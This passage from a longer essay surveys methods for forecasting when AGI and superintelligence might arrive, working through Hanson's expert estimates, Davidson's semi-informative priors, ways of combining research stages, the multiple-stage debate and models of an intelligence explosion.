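The research tasks that AI might take over are evidence about how fast the work will go, so they don't have to be necessary steps. People could in principle build AGI without ever handing their research to a machine. A stage such as "AI runs the experiments" is therefore not necessary, but a forecaster can't ignore it, because reaching it would shorten every stage that remains. It makes sense to use missing abilities to list what is left to do, and research tasks to estimate how fast it will get done. A forecaster who counts both as stages and adds up their durations will get a date that is too late.

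### The share of the way covered

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, found a way to estimate how long the work will take without listing what remains to be done. At a conference in 2012, he asked himself what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability his old field had covered in twenty years. His answer, in *AI Progress Estimate*, was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed, and over the next five years he asked experts in other areas the same question.

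If a field covers a share *s* of the distance in twenty years, and the pace stays constant, the whole journey takes 20/*s* years. At 10% that is 200 years and at 5% it is 400. Twenty of those years have already passed when the expert answers, so the time left is 180 to 380 years. The individual answers vary far more than this:

| Field and year of answer | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
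|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | already past human level | 0 |

The sample is tiny. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page its editors kept updating, lists fourteen people besides the first conference group. These were people Hanson happened to meet at talks and workshops, and several fields had only one respondent.

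Assuming a constant pace is a bigger problem. Suppose a field covers 5% of the way in its first twenty years, then twice as much in each twenty-year period as in the one before. It reaches 75% after another sixty years and finishes about six years later, so the time left is about 66 years instead of the 380 implied by a constant pace. Hanson's early respondents saw no acceleration, which was a fair reason not to assume any. But in four of the answers on the AI Impacts list, respondents report acceleration, and in three of those, from 2015 and 2016, they describe it as recent.

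We can now check these extrapolations for language. At a constant pace, the 20% answer of 2013 would put human-level language processing in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 answer of 10% would put it in 2196. By 2026, language models were already so fluent that Brooks's language goal looked nearly complete. They still have gaps, but it would be hard to argue that closing them will take another 170 years.

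The phrase "the way" is also unclear. There is no standard measure of the distance between a 1992 program and a person, so two experts who agree on every fact could give different percentages. Peter Norvig, a prominent AI researcher, gave no percentage and said instead that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable. Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since experts might otherwise redefine their field around whatever had worked. But his question treats progress in each field as separate, and a single method can advance several fields at once.

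Recent progress hasn't persuaded Hanson that AGI is near. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says it probably won't arrive until 2150. Impressive demonstrations in 1983 convinced him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to work on it. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. That is a good reason to distrust excitement about a demonstration, but it doesn't fix the arithmetic behind the share-of-the-way estimate, which is weak support for a horizon of a century or more.

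### How long similar projects took

Another approach is to ignore the state of AI and look at how often comparable efforts succeed. Tom Davidson developed this approach in detail for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort is going into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

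Davidson starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

This gives absurd results for AGI. Before any failures, the formula gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on how long each trial lasts. If trials last a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

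Davidson's remedy is to set the chance for the first trial from historical experience. His central figure is 1/300. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is then 1/(300 + *n*), as if the forecaster had started out having seen one success in 300 attempts. The chance of failing in that year is (299 + *n*)/(300 + *n*). To get the chance of failing in each of the next *m* years, multiply:

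(299 + *n*)/(300 + *n*) × (300 + *n*)/(301 + *n*) × … × (298 + *n* + *m*)/(299 + *n* + *m*)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (299 + *n*)/(299 + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m*/(299 + *n* + *m*)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years. For the 16 years from then to the end of 2036, the formula gives a 16/379 chance of AGI, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's published figure. By the start of 2026 there had been 69 failed years, so the chance of AGI is 50/418, or about 12%, within 50 years and 100/468, or about 21%, within 100 years.

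This version of the method gives AGI about a one-in-eight chance of arriving within 50 years, only about a 9% chance of arriving in 50 to 100 years, and a nearly 80% chance of taking more than a century. Someone who finds the model convincing would therefore expect AGI to most likely take much longer than the forecast of 50 to 100 years.

### Where 1/300 comes from

The starting figure matters more than anything else in the model. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, and he says that all his arguments for it are fairly weak.

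The comparison he trusts most is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and then tries to correct for having picked only successes. A 1/300 chance of success in the first year gives a 25% chance within a century of work.

A second class contains technologies that transformed work and society. He counts only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing faster. That suggests an upper limit of about 1/130 a year. He also considers the other ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we would expect far more breakthroughs than normally occur. Finally, he looks at notable conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1/170 a year.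 This class has the best data, but he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

Davidson considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. The last two columns here apply his formula from the start of 2026:

| Chance in the first year | By 2036, as seen from 2020 | Within 50 years of 2026 | Within 100 years of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 12% | 21% |
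| 1/100 | 8.9% | 23% | 37% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 30% | 46% |

Even with 1/50, which Davidson calls optimistic, AGI is slightly less likely than not to arrive within a century. The results for 1/1000 are low because that forecaster started out expecting the problem to be extremely hard, and seventy years of failure barely changes those results. People who argue that AI researchers won't succeed soon because they have failed for so long therefore have less evidence than they think.

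### Counting researchers or computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort. In Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, one trial becomes a 4% increase in the number of AI researchers, since research fields typically grow by about that much each year. His preferred source suggests that AI was growing at 11% a year, which gives nearly three trials a year. Applying that rate to the past as well gives about 176 failed trials by 2020, and another 44 trials would take place by 2036. The formula then gives 44/519, or about 8%. This is double the earlier figure rather than triple because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

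The effect on the long-range forecast depends on how long the growth continues. If AI research kept growing at 11%, the same arithmetic from 2026 would give a 22% chance within 50 years and 36% within 100. If growth fell back to 4% after ten years, the chances would be 12% and 19%, almost the same as when counting calendar years.

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 20% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. He gets this figure by assuming that 1% more researchers are worth about as much as 5% more computation, a ratio he bases on one analysis of image classification and calls merely suggestive. As a check, he uses two biological benchmarks. One version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers have used as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in thirty years. Another substitutes all the computation in animal nervous systems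 over the course of evolution. His estimates of those two quantities differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. His central estimate from computing power is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

To combine the three, he starts with equal weights, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then reduces the weight of the versions that gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020. The combined probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He also calculates that if 2025 passed without AGI, the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6%.

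One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a restatement of the model by the research group Epoch AI, objected that AGI research had no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. The reader is right that there was no literal first trial, but this weakens the method less than the reader suggests. A forecaster can choose 1/300 because a 25% chance in the first century seems reasonable, without believing that anything special happened in 1957.

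A more important limitation is that the model leaves out how close AI now is to AGI and how fast it is improving, which is a large omission given the progress of the past few years. Davidson says he is offering only a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, not an overall view.

Davidson also tested a version of his model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, and after about fifty years the two models' estimates for the next year were within a factor of two of each other. This is because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in the staged version, so there may be only one left. A forecaster with good reason to think that several hard steps remain should use lower near-term figures than Davidson's, and one who thinks only one problem is left should probably use higher ones.

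### Judging a stage directly

Forecasters often estimate how long a stage will take by judgment alone, as Newman openly does. About two years passed between GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3, and he counts one major breakthrough in that time. He thinks AGI needs several more, so he expects getting there from o3 to take at least twice as long. That is why he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 even in his fast scenario. But the rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Someone who also counted improvements in how developers train and prompt models would get a faster rate, but might also conclude that AGI needs more breakthroughs.

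Direct estimates are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when similar projects have overrun. People picture the steps they know about and leave too little time for the ones they don't. This happened with the driverless cars, where each problem the developers solved exposed another. The obvious correction is to look up how long comparable stages took and move the estimate towards that figure, but how far to move it is less clear for AI. Newman also points out that people have recently made confident claims that AI wouldn't do something for a long time, and AI has done it almost at once. Brooks's remark about programming was one of these claims.

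Growing research effort pushes the other way. Suppose a stage would take *L* years at today's level of effort, and effort grows at a rate *g* per year. If progress is proportional to effort, the stage takes:

ln(1 + *gL*)/*g* years

If research effort grows 11% a year, a stage that would take 20 years at constant effort takes a little under 11. But if the forecaster got the 20 years from past projects, those fields were usually growing too, perhaps by 4% a year. In 20 years they did about as much work as today's researchers would do in 31 years at constant effort, and that much work takes more than 13 years at 11% growth. Using the 11-year figure would therefore count some of the growth twice. If ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, growth shortens the stage by even less.

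AI assistance has a similar limit. If AI makes half the work in a project ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the project still takes 55% as long. This is Amdahl's law, which Newman uses to explain why AI might be superb at coding and still do little to speed up the next breakthrough. Waiting for experiments, obtaining computing power and deciding what to try next can all still delay a project.

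Direct judgments are also unstable. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes forecasts shortening after the first reasoning models, then lengthening past their starting point in the second half of the year. 80,000 Hours later reported that another swing towards shorter timelines was well under way by the time he published that account. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months. Some of this was a reasonable response to better systems. But if people thought a stage would take fifteen years in October and five in December, the estimated range should probably include both.

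Hanson is more dismissive of estimates for stages that are still decades away. He argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that nobody should believe AI researchers who give 50-year timescales, because their answers change when the question is reworded and people are overconfident about abstract, distant things. That criticism also applies to his own respondents' percentages.

### Which method suits which stage

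The share-of-the-way method works when progress can be measured in some unit. Davidson gives the example of the number of transistors on a chip, since it rose fairly steadily and anyone could count it. A stage defined by a measured quantity, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, is a reasonable candidate, but "common sense" isn't because it has no such unit.

Reference classes suit stages that nobody knows how to complete. If many close precedents took similar lengths of time, a forecaster can use their typical length. Davidson's formula is for cases with only loose precedents and deep uncertainty. Direct judgment is most useful when prototypes already exist and the remaining work is fairly clear. The best judge is someone who knows the problem and has already seen the historical figures.

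The methods can be combined to estimate how long continual learning will take. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for it, so there is no progress to extrapolate from. Brooks's range of ten to twenty years from a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration can serve as the reference class, with 15 years as the median. In Davidson's model, a 1/16 chance of success in the first year gives that median. Ramsundar points to a paper from ten years earlier in which researchers were already struggling with many of the same difficulties, which makes ten failed years. The chance of success within the next 15 years is then 15/(15 + 10 + 15), or about 38%. With medians of 10 and 20 years, it would be 43% and 33%. Counting nearly three trials a year, to allow for the field's unusual growth, raises the 38% to about 49%.

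Ramsundar sees "a reasonable chance" that researchers will still be struggling with the problem more than 15 years from now, which is roughly consistent with these figures. That is harder to reconcile with his better-than-even odds of reaching AGI within 15 years, since he says AGI requires continual learning and four other abilities.

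## Adding the stages up to a date

The five-stage forecast comes to 50 years if every stage takes ten and 100 if every stage takes twenty. How likely 55 years is compared with 75 depends on how the stages relate, for example whether they overlap or tend to overrun together. Many people who hear "50 to 100 years" will assume the two are about equally likely, but the stage lengths alone don't imply that.

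### Five stages in a row

Suppose each stage is equally likely to take any length from 10 to 20 years, and a delay in one doesn't make a delay in the next more likely. Each stage then takes 15 years on average, so the total averages 75 years, which puts arrival around 2101.

Long and short stages partly cancel out, so the total varies much less than "50 to 100" suggests. The 80% range is about 67 to 83 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. The chance of arrival in under 60 years is 1 in 120, and in under 55 years it is 1 in 3,840.

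Anyone can check this in a spreadsheet by picking a random length for each stage, adding the five lengths, repeating this 10,000 times and sorting the totals. The 1,000th and 9,000th totals mark the ends of the 80% range. The same procedure works for more complicated versions that have no simple formula.

To get a range close to 50 to 100, the stages must all run short or all run long together. If *s* is the standard deviation of one stage, *n* is the number of stages and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, then:

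standard deviation of the total = *s* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

The standard deviation of each stage, *s*, is 2.9 years. If the five stages are independent, the standard deviation of their total is 6.5 years. A correlation of 0.5 between stages raises that to 11.2 years and widens the 80% range to roughly 60 to 90 years. With a correlation of 1, all the stages take the same length of time, and the 80% range is 55 to 95 years.

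Some correlation between the stage lengths is realistic. A long slump in research funding would delay every stage, and better research tools would speed up every remaining stage. All five estimated lengths also depend on the same guess about how long a research idea takes to mature, so if that guess is wrong for one stage, it is probably wrong for the others. The full range of 50 to 100 years is therefore reasonable to defend, but it mostly reflects the fact that nobody knows how long a typical stage lasts.

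### Overlapping and finished stages

Researchers don't have to finish one of Brooks's goals before starting another. If they worked on all five stages at once, the date would depend on the slowest stage. The longest of *n* independent stages, each uniformly distributed between 10 and 20 years, takes 10 + 10*n*/(*n* + 1) years on average. For five stages that is a little over 18 years.

This goes too far, because the fifth stage combines the other four and can't really start until they are nearly done. If the first four overlap, they take 18 years on average and the last adds 15, for a total of 33 years, which is still less than half of the original 75.

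The assumption that overlapping stages keep their full speed is much easier to defend than the assumption that stages happen one at a time. Five teams that share one budget would each go more slowly than a single team with all the money. But Brooks's ten to twenty years comes from a history in which people were always working on many ideas at once, so the figure already allows for some competition over people and money.

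If language is complete, the four remaining stages would take between 40 and 80 years in total. If the stage lengths are independent, the 80% range is 52 to 68 years. A forecaster who also drops dexterity, on the grounds that a superintelligent system could do without it, has three stages left, which would take 30 to 60 years.

### Stages that speed up

AI may do more of the research as it improves, which would make later stages shorter. Suppose the first stage takes 15 years and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. The total is 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + 1.9 + 0.9, or about 29 years. In general, if the first stage takes *L* years and each later stage takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, *n* stages take:

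*L* × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) years

The total depends heavily on *r*. It is 61 years if each stage is only 10% shorter than the last, and 92 years if ideas get harder to find and each stage is 10% longer.

If each stage takes half as long as the one before, the first takes more than half of the 29 years, so an error there matters more than errors in all the other stages combined. Extra stages add little time, and even a hundred would take less than 30 years in total. That is a good reason to doubt that the halving could continue for long, since experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

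The same list can also produce a forecast of less than ten years. If a forecaster gives the first stage five years and each later stage half as long as the one before it, all five stages take 9.7 years.

### Stages that overrun

A research stage can overrun by decades, but it can't finish more than a few years early. The range of 10 to 20 years doesn't reflect this, because it treats early and late finishes as equally likely and rules out a stage of 25 years.

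To allow for this, suppose each stage's length has an 80% range of 5 to 40 years and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is √(5 × 40), or about 14 years, slightly less than before. But the occasional very long stage raises the average to nearly 20.

The five medians add up to 71 years, but the median of the total is near 90 because any of the five stages could run far over its median, and very short stages can't save enough time to offset that. The 80% range is roughly 55 to 150 years, and the work has about a 40% chance of taking more than a century.

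People who estimate by picturing how a project will go probably have its most likely length in mind, which for these stages is only a little over seven years. Adding those gives 37 years. So a forecaster could add up the same beliefs to get 37, 71 or 90 years depending on which figure they took from each stage, and only the last is the median of the total. (Adding medians does work if the stages are perfectly correlated. The median is then 71 years, but the 80% range becomes 25 to 200.)

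The table starts from five independent stages in a row, each taking 10 to 20 years, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Median total (years) | 80% range (years) | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 67–83 | 2101 |
| All stages run short or long together | 75 | 55–95 | 2101 |
| One stage is already complete | 60 | 52–68 | 2086 |
| All five happen at once | 19 | 16–20 | 2045 |
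| Four happen at once, then the fifth | 33 | 29–37 | 2059 |
| Each takes half as long as the one before | 29 | 21–37 | 2055 |
| Each has an 80% range of 5–40 years | 90 | 55–150 | 2116 |

A forecaster can also change several assumptions together. Someone who accepts Brooks's ten to twenty years for an ordinary stage might still think that language is complete, dexterity is unnecessary, recognition and social understanding will progress at the same time, and AI will halve the time needed to combine them. The two overlapping stages would then take about 17 years and the last would take 7.5, so the work would end around 2050.

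But Brooks thinks a system with all these abilities would still be well short of human-level intelligence. If closing that gap takes two more stages of 15 years each, for problems nobody has identified yet, the total goes back up to 54 years. People who expect 25 years and people who expect 75 may therefore agree about how long research takes but disagree about how much of it is left and whether it has to happen in order.

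### Multiplying instead of adding

Another kind of staged forecast picks a date, lists what must happen by then, and multiplies the probabilities. The result again depends on whether those events are independent. If researchers work on all five of Brooks's stages at once, each has a 50% chance of finishing within 15 years. The chance that all five do is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, if the stages are independent. If they always finish early or late together, it is 50%.

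Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry to an Open Philanthropy contest. Their ten steps are five things people must achieve by 2043, followed by five "derailments" the world must avoid. They give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have gone well.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
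| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
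| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. No single step looks absurd, and seven of the ten have a probability of at least 60%. For the product to exceed 10%, the geometric average would need to be 79%, compared with 58% here.

The figure is low in large part because the endpoint is so demanding. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and they say this is a much higher bar than an expensive superhuman AGI. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, adds that they would have given higher probabilities for AI that was merely as smart as humans.

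The first superintelligent system could be expensive, have no robot body and exist in only one data centre. Removing the steps for cost, robots and mass production leaves 60% × 40%, multiplied by the chance of avoiding all five derailments, which comes to about 9%. This figure is rough because the authors estimated the derailments for a different endpoint. But it is more than twenty times the headline figure of 0.4%, so people shouldn't use the headline figure as evidence against an early superintelligence in a laboratory.

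### Is the multiplication misleading?

Critics call this kind of estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable beforehand, but objects that a candidate who had survived the first four stages would clearly be much stronger than Silver had thought, and so should have had a better than even chance at each of the last two.

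Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes other mistakes. Forecasters may overlook a route that skips a stage, as happened when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push almost any combined probability towards zero by listing more stages. If nobody gives any stage more than 80%, the combined probability of ten stages can't exceed 11%.

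Still, the chance that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability is estimated as if the earlier things have happened. Businesses use the same method to predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, and it works fairly well. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, asks for many more examples before anyone concludes that the method generally misleads. That seems right, since one surprising election isn't enough evidence. It is more useful to ask whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made these particular mistakes.

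They handled dependence between the steps better than some critics assumed, because they didn't multiply ten independent forecasts. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the first four steps have succeeded, and they say it would be much lower without that assumption.

The war step is weaker. Much of the estimated risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the estimate is supposed to assume that chip production has already expanded enormously. A critic pointed out that this expansion would probably make Taiwan less important. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that they may have relied too much on where factories are today. Still, removing the risk of war entirely would raise the product only to 0.57%.

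The objection about alternative routes is more serious. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that good algorithms and cheap computing can substitute for each other, so a bad result on one step needn't prevent success if another goes very well. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 3% instead of 50%. Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional. Christiano didn't think this answered the objection, and it doesn't seem to, because conditional probabilities account for how steps affect each other but don't help if a step wasn't necessary.

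The two also disagreed about how fast an AI would learn. Christiano noted that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and that a company could run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, so he couldn't see why learning would take as long as twenty years. Sanders answered that if AGI arrived in 2038, it would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. Running many copies helps when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in Go, but it helps less when the AI has to act in the real world and wait for the results, as developers of self-driving cars have found. This is a good reason to expect that some jobs will take years to automate, but a weaker reason to think that AI research will be one of them.

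For the cost step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's useful computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and spread their estimates for AGI widely around that. Christiano objected that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. If driving takes a tenth of the brain, the brain-based figure is at least 100,000 times too high for driving. Sanders called the argument excellent but was reluctant to change his estimate, because the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar cities and rare situations. He said that lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would raise the final product to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

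The estimate's biggest weakness is that its list of surprises includes five events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. Another critic suggested three that could: an international race, a huge flood of investment after an economic boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even at 1% each, it is 3.3%. The critic admitted that such events would have less effect on a world set to miss 2043 by decades than a derailment would have on a world only just on schedule. The authors replied that they hadn't assigned these scenarios an explicit probability, and that assigning one was very reasonable.

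This is a large concession, because the "less than 1%" estimate then depends on leaving out unlikely good luck. When an estimate is as small as 0.4%, a neglected route with a 2% chance adds more to the probability than everything on the list.

Someone who wants AGI to look likely can make the opposite mistake by listing ten separate routes, giving each a 10% chance, and adding them up to 100%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%, and it is lower if they tend to fail together.

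Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also defend their framework against the charge that it is a trick that makes everything look impossible. The same method gives them 41% by 2100, which requires the ten steps to average about 91% each. They evidently think most of the steps are very likely to happen eventually, and that the difficulty is getting all of them done in twenty years. That fits better with a long forecast than with a claim that AGI is out of reach.

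It also suggests a better way to handle the derailments. A war or a depression usually delays research without stopping it for good. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a war and how many years it would delay research, then add those years to the total, instead of multiplying by the chance of avoiding a war. A five-year delay would matter far more to a forecast for 2043 than to one for 2100.

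### Reporting a range of dates

These versions give totals ranging from under 20 years to well over a century. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) argues that most people should keep that spread rather than pick the most convincing version and publish its median.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. His second is that many forecasters people think of as confident have very wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. In the forecast Ord quotes, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

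Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. The 50-to-100-year forecast therefore falls within his 80% range, but far later than his median.

The argument from disagreement is good, but it assumes that the people who disagree are about equally well placed to judge. One commenter on the essay, who gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, said that taking other experts into account hardly changed that view. Also, if someone arrives at a range as wide as 3 to 100 years without considering how the stages fit together, it may only mean that they haven't thought about it much.

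A forecaster can produce a broad distribution for the five-stage example by giving each version a weight and averaging the probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four versions get 25% each: the original stages in a row, four stages at once followed by the fifth, stages that halve in length, and stages with an 80% range of 5 to 40 years.

| By | Chance that all five stages are complete |
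|---|---|
| 2050 | 6% |
| 2076 | 52% |
| 2101 | 71% |
| 2126 | 90% |

The median, about 2066, is a poor summary. Two of the versions finish before then and the other two mostly finish after 2086, so the chance of completion in the twenty years after the median is only about 4%. The median is also unstable, because allowing a 10% chance that researchers never complete the stages moves it to about 2089 without any change to the four versions.

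Ord makes a similar point about Kokotajlo's forecast. If Kokotajlo said "four years", most people would take him to mean "three to five years", but he thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Ord instead divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A minister can see from this that planning only for the most likely term would be a mistake.

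He also warns against two ways to misuse a broad range. One is to pick the most convenient date because experts consider it possible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until it is too late to prepare.

A forecaster who used the four versions above, and kept the 10% chance that general machine intelligence never arrives, might report a 5% chance by 2050, 46% by 2076 and 81% by 2126. The forecaster should also publish the weights, so that a reader who thinks the stages will overlap can raise the weight on that version and recalculate the chances.

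## How long from general intelligence to superintelligence

Estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence, a period known as takeoff, range from a few months to more than a century. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could therefore disagree by many decades about when superintelligence will arrive. Most of the disagreement about takeoff is over how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

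### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a short takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

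Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't cover the step from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A machine that is only as good as a person at AI research seems to add one more researcher to a field of thousands.

The usual answer is that a company can run many copies of a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. They therefore estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers,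 give or take a factor of ten.

That assumes an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. But even if it cost a thousand times as much, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, still more than the thousands that frontier companies employ.

The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if research has to wait for something AI can't supply. Good's conclusion also depends on each gain in ability raising research output by more than the next gain requires.

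### The growth condition

Economists have an equation for this. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *E* be the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues model progress as:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra output comes from extra research effort, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting that into the equation, and dividing by *A* to get the growth rate, gives:

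growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The ratio *λ*/*β*, which they call *r*, therefore has to exceed 1 for an explosion.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace. The table compares their case, which is above the threshold, with one at the threshold and one equally far below it.

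| Case | *λ* − *β* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| At the threshold | 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| Below the threshold | −0.39 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times better. By then, progress in the first case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

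The third case is also realistic. If *β* is unchanged, *r* is about 0.6 in this case, and the 90% ranges around the three estimates of *r* start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07. The takeoff is still fairly short by the standards of a 50-to-100-year forecast, so missing the threshold rules out an explosion but doesn't necessarily add many decades.

A *λ* of 1.40 looks odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes *λ* to be at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Historical growth rates give more information about the ratio *r* than about *λ* and *β* separately, so it seems fair to lower *λ* to 1 and keep *r* the same. A tenfold acceleration then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

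A bigger problem is that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing very fast. Some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers, in which case *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also give reasons why *r* might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

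The equation can't hold for long, because above the threshold the doubling times add up to about 19 months, after which *A* would be infinite. Ord emphasises the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. If that time has a fixed minimum, growth can't become infinite by any finite date. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so this limit might apply quite early. The factor of improvement could still increase with each generation, which would be fast enough for a takeoff of a few years.

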